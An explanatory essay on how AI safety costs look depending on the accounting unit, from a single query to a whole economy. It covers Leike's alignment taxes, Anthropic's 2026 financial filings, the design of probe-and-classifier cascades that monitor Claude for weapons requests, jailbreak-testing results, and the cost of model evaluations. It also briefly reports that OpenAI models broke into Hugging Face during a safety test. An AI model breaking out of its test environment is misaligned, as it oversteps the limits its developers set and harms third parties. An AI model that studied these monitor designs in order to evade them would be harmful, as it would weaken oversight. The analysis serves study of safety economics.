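# Which unit of accounting should judge whether an AI safety measure is affordable

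## How the same safety cost can look small or large

Companies that develop AI systems spend money, computing power and time to make them safer. They screen users' requests for dangerous content, test new models before release, and sometimes hold back a model that is ready to sell. Disputes over these measures are often about whether a company or a country can afford them, so it matters a great deal how the cost is stated. For example, a filter that costs a tenth of a cent per request can cost half a billion dollars a year in total.

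AI safety researchers call the extra cost of making a system safe, compared with building it without that work, an alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where many of these researchers write, includes developers' time, extra compute (computing power, measured in chip-hours or in money spent on it) and lost performance in this cost. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to release the unsafe version, to total, where making the system safe leaves it useless and the developer can choose only between an unsafe system and none. Real measures fall between these extremes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates two ways of dealing with the tax: get companies and governments to pay it, or do research that lowers it. Both require some idea of how large the tax is, which can be judged only by comparing it with something else.

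### Five accounting units

An accounting unit is what someone charges a safety cost to and then compares that cost with. Five units cover nearly every argument about AI safety costs.

| Accounting unit | What it covers | A safety cost at this level | Usual comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | One request to a model, and the answer | Running a filter on the request | Price or serving cost of a query |
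| Model | One trained system, up to its release | Testing it for dangerous abilities | Training cost |
| Deployment | One model in use in one product | Monitoring users, launching late | That product's revenue |
| Firm | Everything a company does in a quarter or a year | All its safety staff and compute | Revenue, profit or total compute |
| Economy | All the firms and households of a country | A national programme on AI risk | GDP |

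These units are harder to separate in practice than in the table. A query can be one short question or one step in a long job, because an AI agent may call the model many times while it reads files, runs tests and checks its own work. One model can also have several deployments. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile of the company that makes the Claude models, Anthropic has sold the same underlying model as two products: Fable 5.1, and Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards and was sold only to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Testing the underlying model is a cost of the model, while each product's safeguards are a cost of that product.

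"The cost of a model" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not include the many experiments developers run before the final training run that produces the model they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the final runs' share of R&D compute, which includes all compute used to develop models but none used to serve customers. For the Chinese company MiniMax, the median estimate was about 12%, with a range from 6% to 24%, leaving one family of models out of the final runs. At 12%, a test that uses 1% of R&D compute uses the equivalent of about 8% of the compute for the final runs.

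### What an affordability claim contains

A claim that a measure is affordable needs a cost, a denominator (the total the cost is divided by) and a threshold above which the resulting share is too high. People tend to leave out the threshold, and often the denominator too. For example, "the filter adds only 5%" can't be checked, because it could mean 5% of the cost of serving a query or 5% of revenue, and it includes no reason why 5% would be acceptable.

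Costs also behave differently as a business grows. A fixed cost, such as testing a model once, stays the same however many queries the firm serves. A marginal cost is the extra cost of one more query, such as running a filter on it. An opportunity cost is what the firm gives up by using time, compute or a finished model one way rather than another. It appears on no invoice, so it is easy to forget or inflate. Whether a cost is fixed depends on the unit. The cost of testing doesn't change with the number of queries, but a firm that releases four models a year instead of two pays it twice as often.

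A safety measure is affordable if the payer can bear its cost, and worth it if its benefits exceed that cost. A $1 million filter that stops nothing is affordable for any large AI company but not worth it. A $40 million test might prevent $100 million of harm to the public but bankrupt the small firm that has to run it. In that case, the obvious remedy is to have someone else pay, because the test is worth its cost.

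Whether a measure is worth it depends in turn on the boundary, meaning whose costs and losses count. In its S-1, the form US companies file before first selling stock to the public, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Losses beyond a firm's assets and insurance fall on other people and never reach its income statement, so a safeguard that prevents them will look worse in the firm's accounts than in a country's. Anthropic is, however, a public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and against its stated public purpose. That duty widens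 the boundary for the directors' decisions but not for the firm's accounts.

### Leike's three alignment taxes

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI, gives the most useful breakdown of safety costs. Each of the three taxes has a natural unit.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Leike proposes measuring it by how much more inference compute (compute for running a trained model, as opposed to training it) the aligned model needs to match the original model's score on a task. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one uses twice the compute on each query, so its tax is 100%. Leike adds a second case, in which the model writes four answers on 10% of tasks, and puts the tax at 40%. By the same definition it should be 30%, because four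 answers in place of one means three extra, unless the model first writes an ordinary answer and throws it away. Counting part of the baseline as extra compute is a common mistake, but it doesn't affect the argument here.

A development tax is the effort of aligning a model, in researchers' time, compute, and payments to people who rate its answers, and is naturally measured per model. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, took between 5% and 20% of GPT-3's development cost. But he also thought that most of this effort did not depend on the model's size, so the percentage depends as much on GPT-3's budget as on the work of aligning it. For a model that cost ten times as much to develop, the same effort would be 0.5% to 2%. Leike noted that in practice a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team,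 so the share would not fall that far.

A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI later cut it to about three once it had code and data to reuse. Leike doubted that the trend would simply continue, since more capable models will need alignment methods that nobody has yet built the infrastructure for. The natural unit for this tax is the deployment, because each day of delay costs the firm whatever customers would have paid that day. If a launch would bring in $5 million a day, a firm that delays it by 30 days loses $150 million in sales, less what it would have spent on serving those customers.

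In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) had already made nearly the same distinctions, asking whether a safe system could compete on performance, cost and date. Kokotajlo's scenarios cast doubt on any general exchange rate between the three. If the first project to reach some level of ability gains a decisive lead, a system twice as capable and half the price still loses when it takes 100 days longer to build. If AI takes over the economy gradually, over decades, those 100 days hardly matter, and the outcome depends on price and performance.

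The tax that counts as affordable varies just as widely. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch between models, but that 1,000% could be fine for AI systems doing alignment research inside a lab, where no customer is comparing prices. Suppose that for every $100 spent on developing a new model, the lab would need $1 of compute for automated alignment research if there were no tax. A 1,000% tax would add $10, bringing the total to $11, or 11% of the development cost. The same cost therefore looks much smaller when measured against the whole project than against the alignment compute alone. Leike added that the total would not stay small if the performance tax rose from one generation of models to the next, because the taxes would compound.

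In Leike's other scenario, affordability depends on total dollars instead of percentages. If the world needs to find one lasting solution to alignment, and finding it costs X dollars including the tax, humanity must be able to raise more than X dollars in time. A tenfold tax matters only if it pushes X above the amount humanity can raise by then.

### One filter and one test, in two firms

An invented example shows which of these changes can alter whether a measure seems affordable. A large AI firm serves 500 billion queries a year and charges 4 cents for each, which brings in $20 billion of revenue. Each query costs 2 cents to serve, and the firm's yearly profit after all expenses is $1 billion. It is considering a filter that would add 5%, or 0.1 cent, to the cost of serving each query, and testing that would cost $20 million for each of the two models it releases a year. A small firm has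 the same prices and serving cost and also releases two models a year, but it serves 1 billion queries.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries a year | 500 billion | 1 billion |
| Revenue | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Filter, per year | $500 million | $1 million |
| Filter, share of serving cost | 5% | 5% |
| Filter, share of revenue | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Testing, per year | $40 million | $40 million |
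| Testing, per query | 0.008 cents | 4 cents |
| Testing, share of revenue | 0.2% | 100% |

Someone who opposes the filter will mention the $500 million, and someone who favours it will mention the tenth of a cent. Both figures describe the same cost, so the two people do not disagree yet. If the filter costs *c* per query, the price per query is *p* and there are *q* queries, the filter's share of revenue is *cq*/*pq* = *c*/*p*, which is 2.5% for one query or for 500 billion.

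Testing works differently. With a fixed cost *F* added, the share becomes

(*cq* + *F*) / *pq* = *c*/*p* + *F*/*pq*

and the last term shrinks as the firm grows. For the large firm the two measures together take 2.7% of revenue; for the small one, 102.5%. At these prices testing falls below 1% of revenue only once a firm serves more than 100 billion queries a year. So a change of volume can reverse a verdict, though only for fixed costs.

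The same cost can look small or large depending on the denominator. The large firm's filter is 5% of serving cost, 2.5% of revenue and 50% of profit. The last figure is alarming for shareholders, but it is also the least stable of the three, because it depends on everything else the firm spends money on. If profit were $4 billion, the same filter would take 12.5% of it. A price rise of a tenth of a cent would restore all the lost profit if customers accepted it, though in a market like the one Leike described, they might not.

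Moving the boundary changes the cost itself. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, and each false refusal wastes a dollar's worth of a user's time. The 500 million false refusals a year then cost users $500 million, as much as the firm pays to run the filter, but none of this appears as an expense in the firm's books. The boundary can also be drawn to include people whom the filter protects from fraud or attack, in which case the benefits may be several times the cost.

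The last way to reverse a verdict is to change the threshold from a share of revenue to a fixed sum, neither of which is obviously absurd. If no measure may take more than 3% of revenue, both firms can afford the filter, but only the large firm can afford the testing. If the limit is instead $100 million per measure, the large firm must reject the filter, while the small firm may run a testing programme that costs its entire revenue.

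### Real denominators: Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Real accounts offer more denominators than the example, and some of them move fast. Anthropic's IPO filing gave outsiders their first audited annual figures for the company, along with unaudited ones for 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 30, operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, of which $5.0 billion went on short-term purchases, and staff cost $1.7 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. A hypothetical safety programme of $100 million a quarter would compare with those totals like this:

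| Denominator, third quarter of 2026 | Amount | $100 million as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | 0.6% |
| Compute and infrastructure | $9.9 billion | 1.0% |
| Short-term compute only | $5.0 billion | 2.0% |
| Adjusted operating profit | about $2.5 billion | 4% |
| Staff | $1.7 billion | 6% |
| Operating result | loss of $567 million | none; the loss grows by 18% |

Profit is an unreliable basis for comparison because the same filing can support opposite conclusions about what Anthropic can afford. The programme would have cost about 10% of the company's $974 million operating profit in the second quarter, but in the third quarter there was no operating profit. Part of the change came from a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, without which the third quarter would have been profitable. The adjusted figure in the table, based on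 the 15% margin that Anthropic reported, excludes those donations and stock-based pay. The net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge that arose because the company's convertible notes had become more valuable.

When a company grows quickly, a safety measure's share of annual revenue depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. Sacra gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.6 billion for 2025, the last full year, and estimates an annualized rate of $80 billion at the end of October 2026. A safety budget of $500 million a year is 11% of the 2025 figure and 0.6% of the annualized one. Compute spending has also grown steeply. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $40 billion now on an annualized basis. The $40 million of testing in the invented example would have been 9% of Anthropic's compute spending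 in 2023 but would be 0.1% now. With growth this fast, a safety commitment fixed in dollars becomes a much smaller share of the company's spending, while one fixed as a percentage grows into a very large sum.

The compute line also needs care because it combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of developing models. For 2025, Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, put Anthropic's total expenses at about $9.7 billion and its spending on training models at $4.1 billion. Outsiders can't calculate a filter's cost relative to serving cost from the published total of $9.9 billion, because they don't know how much of it was spent on serving.

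What an extra hour of filtering costs Anthropic depends on whether it has idle chips. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that the company's near-term costs are largely fixed because it contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, much as airlines pay for leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. If chips would otherwise stand idle, running a filter on them costs almost nothing extra. If every chip is busy, Anthropic must either buy more at short notice, at prices it describes as significantly higher than those in its long-term contracts, or turn paying customers away. In the third quarter, its revenue averaged $1.72 per dollar spent on compute, and more per dollar spent on the compute that actually served customers. Anthropic's heavy short-term buying suggests that its chips were busy.

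Some safety costs are lost revenue and never appear as expenses. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Cutting off all those customers would have cost the company most of that revenue, less the expense of serving them, on top of any spending on enforcement.

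Outsiders can use Anthropic's accounts to compare a safety cost with the firm's revenue or its compute bill, but not with the cost of a query, the smallest unit. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic did not report how many tokens (the small pieces of text by which it bills most usage) its models processed, or its revenue and cost per token. Outsiders therefore need measurements from another source to compare a safety cost with the cost of a query.

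## Filters that screen every query for weapons content

Anthropic's researchers have published such measurements for one safeguard, a family of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. The filters are models that check whether users are asking the company's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether Claude's answers provide it. Because the filters run on every exchange, their total overhead grows with the number of queries. Anthropic has reported overheads of 23.7%, close to 5% and about 1%, each a percentage of something slightly different.

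### The 2025 version

Constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of what they should allow and block. It permits recipes for mustard, for example, and forbids recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company had Claude write many sample requests and answers for every category on the list, then varied them, for instance by translating them into other languages. The company trained two classifiers on this material and added harmless queries written by a contractor so that the classifiers would block fewer innocent users. In use, one classifier checks the request, the other checks the answer as the model writes it, and either can stop the exchange.

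Training the classifiers is a fixed cost, but running them adds a marginal cost to every query. Each classifier is a language model, which performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (a number set during training) for every token it processes. A classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, while a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion. If both process the same text, the classifier adds about 15% to the computation, even when the query has nothing to do with weapons.

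Anthropic's first prototype resisted attack well but used so much compute, and refused so many harmless requests, that the company doubted it was practical. The improved version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% across 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round Claude's safety training. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, an increase too small to rule out chance.

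The 23.7% extra inference compute is what Leike calls a performance tax, and is more than twice the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

Testing the filter also had a cost, most of which fell on people outside the firm. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break the system. It estimated that the 339 people who got past at least one of the eight test questions spent about 3,700 hours on the task. The company paid $55,000 in prizes to the four who got past all eight, which comes to roughly $15 for each of the 3,700 hours. A firm that had to hire the same people would have reported a much larger development tax for the same filter.

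### Monitors that reuse the model's own computation

A separate classifier repeats much of the work of the model it guards, because that model has already processed the same text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to reuse that work. They started from a typical setup in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, filters requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adds about 25% to the cost of inference.

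When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Later layers use them, and the system then throws them away. A linear probe takes these numbers, multiplies each by a weight learned from examples, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

*h* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A high score means the activations resemble those that harmful requests produced during training. The other method leaves the guarded model unchanged but adds a retrained copy of its final layer, which labels the request "harmful" or "not". The earlier layers are used both for this label and for the model's normal output.

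The researchers trained both kinds of monitor on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

| Monitor | Extra compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate large classifier | 25% | Strong |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | Slightly better than the large classifier |
| Separate small classifier | 2% | Weaker |
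| Linear probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | About as good as the small classifier |

The two illustrative figures are assumptions, because the true ones depend on details of the models' design that Anthropic keeps secret. An outsider can accept that a probe adds very little compute but can't check whether it adds 0.1% or 0.3%. The study's more serious limit is that nobody had yet attacked these monitors directly, so their scores came from attacks aimed at other filters.

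Cheap monitors become more useful in front of expensive ones. If a first stage costs *c*₁ on every query and passes a fraction *f* of them to a second stage costing *c*₂, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

If a probe adds 0.1% to the compute for every query and passes one query in twenty to a classifier that adds 25%, the average overhead is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35%. In the study's tests, putting a probe or a retrained layer in front of the most compute-intensive classifier cut the compute used for screening more than tenfold, without much loss of accuracy.

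### The 2026 version

Anthropic built its next filter on this plan. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model writes, a probe scores its activations token by token and keeps a running average, so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which processes the request and the answer together. The system refuses only if the weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier, is high. A flag from the probe alone has no effect on the user except perhaps a short delay, so Anthropic can set the probe to flag generously, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

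The probe uses very little compute. For a mid-sized open model, the paper estimates about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. Nearly all the compute therefore goes to the exchanges that reach the second stage.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports about 1% extra compute and a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries, but the two numbers are for different models. The refusal rate comes from a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which the filter scored in the background. The 1% is what the filter would add if Anthropic applied it to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model. This percentage is the filter's compute divided by the model's, so if a model uses twice as much compute and the filter's compute stays the same, the percentage halves without any improvement in the filter.

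The 1% is also an average over queries whose costs vary widely. If 5.5% of exchanges account for nearly all of it, each adds about 18% to its own serving cost (1% divided by 0.055), not far below the 23.7% of the 2025 version. This hardly matters for a general chatbot, but at a vaccine company, where the probe might flag a large part of the traffic, the filter could cost several times the advertised 1%.

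The filter with the lower overhead was also harder to break. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious weakness. That is a lower rate than for any earlier version, though a single case is thin evidence for a rate. So the lower overhead does not seem to have weakened protection. At 1%, it is also far below the level that had worried Leike, who co-wrote the paper.

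### Forty times cheaper, or eight

The paper's abstract reports a 40-fold saving in compute "compared to our baseline exchange classifier". The exchange classifier was an intermediate design that replaced the older system's two classifiers with a single one that processed both sides of the conversation. It worked better than the older system but used 50% more compute. A reader who assumes the 40-fold saving is relative to the older system will therefore overestimate it, as the paper's comparison of four systems shows.

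| System | Compute (older system = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older two-classifier system | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| 2026 production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

Dividing 150 by 3.5 gives about 43, which the paper rounds to 40. The reduction is about 29-fold against the older system (100 divided by 3.5) and 8-fold against the immediately preceding system, a two-stage cascade that used a small classifier instead of a probe as its first stage. Cunningham and colleagues also report the 8-fold figure and name the baseline each time, but the 40 can mislead readers when someone repeats it without its baseline.

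Some of the improvement also had little to do with the new designs. Replacing the exchange classifier with the cascade cut costs by a factor of 5.4, but the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut them by a factor of three, largely because it was run more efficiently.

The choice of baseline can even determine whether refusals appear to have risen or fallen. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the older system in the paper's comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that rate is 32%. Compared with the cascade, refusals rose by 39%. The 0.38% was also measured differently, as an increase over the unguarded model in a small sample of conversations, while the 0.05% includes everything the new filter flagged in a month, including any requests it was right to flag.

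I think 29 is the fairest single number for the compute saving, since most people want to know how the new filter compares with the design Anthropic first announced.

### From the query to the firm

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a third figure in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that on some models, which he does not name, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons are "close to 5% of total inference costs", which cuts into the company's margins. The cascade could plausibly be the source of this figure. If the older system added 23.7%, the cascade, at 27.8% of that overhead, would add between 6% and 7%.

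Amodei's 5% is a share of the total, including the filter, whereas 23.7% and 1% are additions to the compute used by the unguarded model. An addition of *a* is *a*/(1 + *a*) of the total, so a filter that adds 23.7% takes up 19.2% of the total. A filter that adds 1% still takes up about 1%.

To count the filter as a cost to the whole firm, one has to know how much of the firm's compute serves customers, and Anthropic's accounts do not report this separately. Suppose that Anthropic's compute bill is $10 billion a quarter, close to the actual bill for the third quarter of 2026, that half of it is spent on inference, and that every model uses the same filter.

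| Filter | Share of the $5 billion inference bill | Cost per quarter | Share of $17 billion revenue | Relative to the $567 million operating loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 version | 19.2% | $958 million | 5.6% | 169% |
| Amodei's figure | 5% | $250 million | 1.5% | 44% |
| 2026 version | 1% | $50 million | 0.3% | 9% |

If inference were only a quarter of the bill, every dollar figure would halve. The middle row would still support both sides of an argument. A critic of the filter can say its cost is equal to 44% of the company's operating loss, and a supporter can say it is 1.5% of revenue. With the 2025 version, the critic could also say that the filter alone had turned a profit of about $390 million into a loss, but the same would be true of any other expense of that size.

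The filter's cost is again a steadier share of revenue than of operating loss. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). On the same assumptions, a 5% filter would have cost $224 million, or 1.4% of revenue, almost the same share as in the third quarter. The operating loss for those six months was about $690 million, based on the nine-month total in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so the filter would have equalled 32% of the loss, compared with 44% in the third quarter.

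All these sums value the filter's compute at what Anthropic pays for it, but the opportunity cost is higher if every chip is busy. A filter that takes 5% of inference compute leaves 95% for answering queries, so without it the same chips could answer 5.3% more. At third-quarter prices, that would bring in up to $890 million of extra revenue, more than three times the $250 million. The actual gain could be smaller because the extra customers might not exist and subscribers pay the same however much they use.

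The fixed costs are small compared with any of these numbers. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 1,736 hours of testing for the 2026 version cost about $350,000, roughly 0.1% of one quarter's running cost at Amodei's rate. Each new model needs a retrained probe, because the probe depends on that model's activations, but training one is cheap. For the small firm in the earlier example, with revenue of $40 million a year, the same testing would cost almost 1% of annual revenue, which the firm could afford but would notice.

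### What refusals cost biologists

A false refusal uses hardly any compute, and may even save some because the model stops writing. But it burdens the user, who has to rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up.

In the earlier example, a query costs 2 cents to serve, so a filter that adds 1% costs 0.02 cents per query. If it wrongly refuses 0.05% of queries, refusals cost as much as the added compute when each one costs the user 40 cents. The 2025 version added 23.7% to the cost of serving a query and wrongly refused 0.38% of queries, so its break-even point is about $1.25 per refusal. A few minutes of a professional's time is worth more than either amount. As the filter's compute cost has fallen, refusals have therefore become a larger share of its cost to society, even though they may have become rarer.

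The average also doesn't show who is refused. A filter for weapons content is unlikely to block a request for a pasta recipe, but it is more likely to block people who work on pathogens or toxins, because they use many of the same words as an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is one reason to have a second stage. Suppose that life scientists send 1% of all queries and receive all the false refusals. An overall false refusal rate of 0.05% would then block 5% of their requests. If each blocked request wastes half an hour of a scientist's time, at $50 an hour, the loss is $25 per request, about 60 times the break-even figure.

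When a filter wrongly refuses scientists' queries, only a little of the harm shows up in the firm's accounts, as lost sales when frustrated scientists cancel. A company that judges its filter by compute costs alone has a reason to set the threshold too strictly, since extra refusals appear to add no cost. One that relies on customer complaints may set it too loosely.

Vetting each customer once, instead of relying on a check of each query, can reduce the burden. Anthropic already does this for buyers of Mythos 5.1, including life scientists. Vetting turns part of the cost of refusals into a fixed cost per customer, so it suits heavy users best. If approval cost $500, a scientist who sends 5,000 queries a year and would otherwise lose $25 on 5% of them would save $6,250 a year. Someone who sends 50 queries would save about $60, less than the approval would cost. However, a dishonest or careless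 customer with approved access may be able to get help that the general product would refuse.

### Amodei's defence of the cost

Amodei accepts the loss of margin from the filters and justifies it by the size of the harm they are meant to prevent. A biological attack could kill millions of people, and by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested that its models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Nearly all the people protected are outside the firm, so his defence makes sense as accounting only if the boundary includes them.

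The filter's compute costs $250 million a quarter, or $1 billion a year. An attack that killed a million people would cause a loss of $10 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. By this rough calculation, the filter would cover its compute cost if it lowered the chance of such an attack by just one in 10,000 each year. Even if refusals cost users another $1 billion a year, the required reduction would only double, to one in 5,000.

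It is harder to say whether the filter achieves even that. Amodei takes most seriously the objection that few people who want to kill on this scale have the patience for a project lasting months, even with an AI model to guide them. He replies that motives change and that one attack would be enough. The filter's value also depends on what other companies do. Some run similar filters, but not all do, and if an equally capable model without one is available, Anthropic's filter may only delay an attacker.

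Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma among AI companies, in which each can lower its costs by dropping its classifiers and no law stops it. On the assumptions above, Anthropic would save $250 million a quarter by doing so, while almost all of the added risk would fall on other people. That saving is not huge for this market. Nolan reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. But a company that is already cutting prices may look for savings of this size.

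Amodei would begin with laws that require companies to be transparent about their safeguards, and thinks the time for more specific rules on biological weapons may be approaching. A rule requiring every company to run a filter would not lower the compute cost, but it would remove most of the competitive disadvantage. The price rise that pays for the filter in the earlier example would then be easier to pass on to customers, who could not avoid it by switching to another company under the same rule.

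## Testing a model, holding it back and delaying the next one

Developers pay for a test once per model, unlike a filter, so people usually compare the cost of testing with the cost of training. On that basis, testing is cheap for a large developer and sometimes unaffordable for a small one. For the large developer, the delay costs more than the tests, because a finished model earns little or nothing until testing ends.

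### The bill for the tests

Most published prices are for benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that measure what a model can do. A safety test costs at least as much, because it also needs specialists to design dangerous tasks and interpret the results. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single run of nine models through nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or $4,400 per model. AI agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence. Eight runs would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

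The price also depends on the model. Running *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark about earth science and natural hazards, cost $3,272 on Claude Fable 5 and $43 on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. Part of the cost of testing therefore varies with the model, whereas in the invented example both firms paid a fixed $20 million per model. A small developer with a small model saves on compute but not on specialists.

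Much of the money spent on testing goes on tasks that models fail. For *AutoformBench* (2026), nine models tried to translate advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check, which cost $125,606 in total. Failed attempts took 62% of this, and the 59 tasks that no model solved took almost $30,000. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the result is reassuring only if the model had enough compute to try properly. Most tests of agents cap that compute. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how the measured abilities changed when researchers raised the caps. A developer can therefore control part of its own testing bill by choosing the cap, and a low cap both saves money and makes the model look safer.

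According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply, but the cost of benchmarking has stayed flat or risen, probably because people now want to test larger models that reason at greater length.

Some tests require spending on more than compute. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

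A thorough testing programme could therefore cost millions of dollars. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, includes a guess of about that size for a year of thorough and timely testing of new abilities. The table below assumes $5 million per model and compares that figure and the $36,000 benchmark bill with the cost of a training run. The training costs of the three GPT models come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which also quotes Amodei's prediction of about $1 billion for the leading models of 2024.

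| Training run | Cost of training | Repeated benchmarks, $36,000 | Full programme, $5 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | $50,000 | 71% | 10,000% |
| GPT-3 | $2.1 million | 1.7% | 240% |
| GPT-4 | $41 million | 0.09% | 12% |
| Amodei's prediction for 2024 | $1 billion | 0.004% | 0.5% |

Nobody would spend $5 million testing a model as weak as GPT-2 for dangerous abilities, but a small developer today can build something far more capable on a modest budget, especially by starting from another company's model. Hugging Face's article calls testing a "rounding error" beside a training run of $50 million to $100 million. That is fair for benchmarks, but the full $5 million programme would add 5% to 10%. For small scientific models, testing can cost far more than a single training run. Testing one new design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, means training it 80 times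 at about $30 a run, or about $2,400 in total.

For a large company, total training spending is a better denominator than the cost of one run. Four full programmes would have cost $20 million, or 0.5% of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on training in 2025.

Outside testers have no such budget, and they usually pay list prices, which include the developer's profit margin. Comparing six models on PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published AI research, costs more than $150,000 at three runs per model. Hugging Face also points out that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for nearly the same test. If all four ran the $36,000 set, the total cost to the economy would be $144,000. Shared records could avoid much of this duplication, although an independent rerun provides some check on the developer.

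The testing budget also leaves out the harm that a test can do. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. The developer may never count the victim's costs from such an accident as part of testing.

### What counts as a new model

Even if the price per test stays the same, the yearly bill depends on how many models need testing. The large firm in the invented example has $20 billion of revenue and makes two full releases a year. Suppose it also issues ten point updates, such as a move from version 5.1 to 5.2, and its customers make 10,000 fine-tuned versions by training its models a little further on their own data.

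| What needs the $5 million programme | Tests a year | Yearly bill | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full releases | 2 | $10 million | 0.05% |
| Full releases and point updates | 12 | $60 million | 0.3% |
| All of these and fine-tuned versions | 10,012 | $50 billion | 250% |

The last row is absurd, but ignoring fine-tuned versions is risky, because even a little further training can weaken a model's safeguards. A cheap first stage helps here, as it did with the filters, though the total then depends mostly on how often the first check raises an alarm. If every fine-tuned version gets a $4,400 automated check and one in a thousand goes on to the full programme, the average cost is $9,400 per version and the total is $94 million, or 0.5% of revenue. If one in a hundred goes on, the total is $544 million.

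The rule for which models must be tested matters as much as the price of each test. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Compute is fairly easy to measure, but the cost of this rule would depend on whether a fine-tuned version's total includes the compute used to train the original model. Including it would mean testing every customized version of a model above the threshold, while excluding it would exempt nearly all of them.

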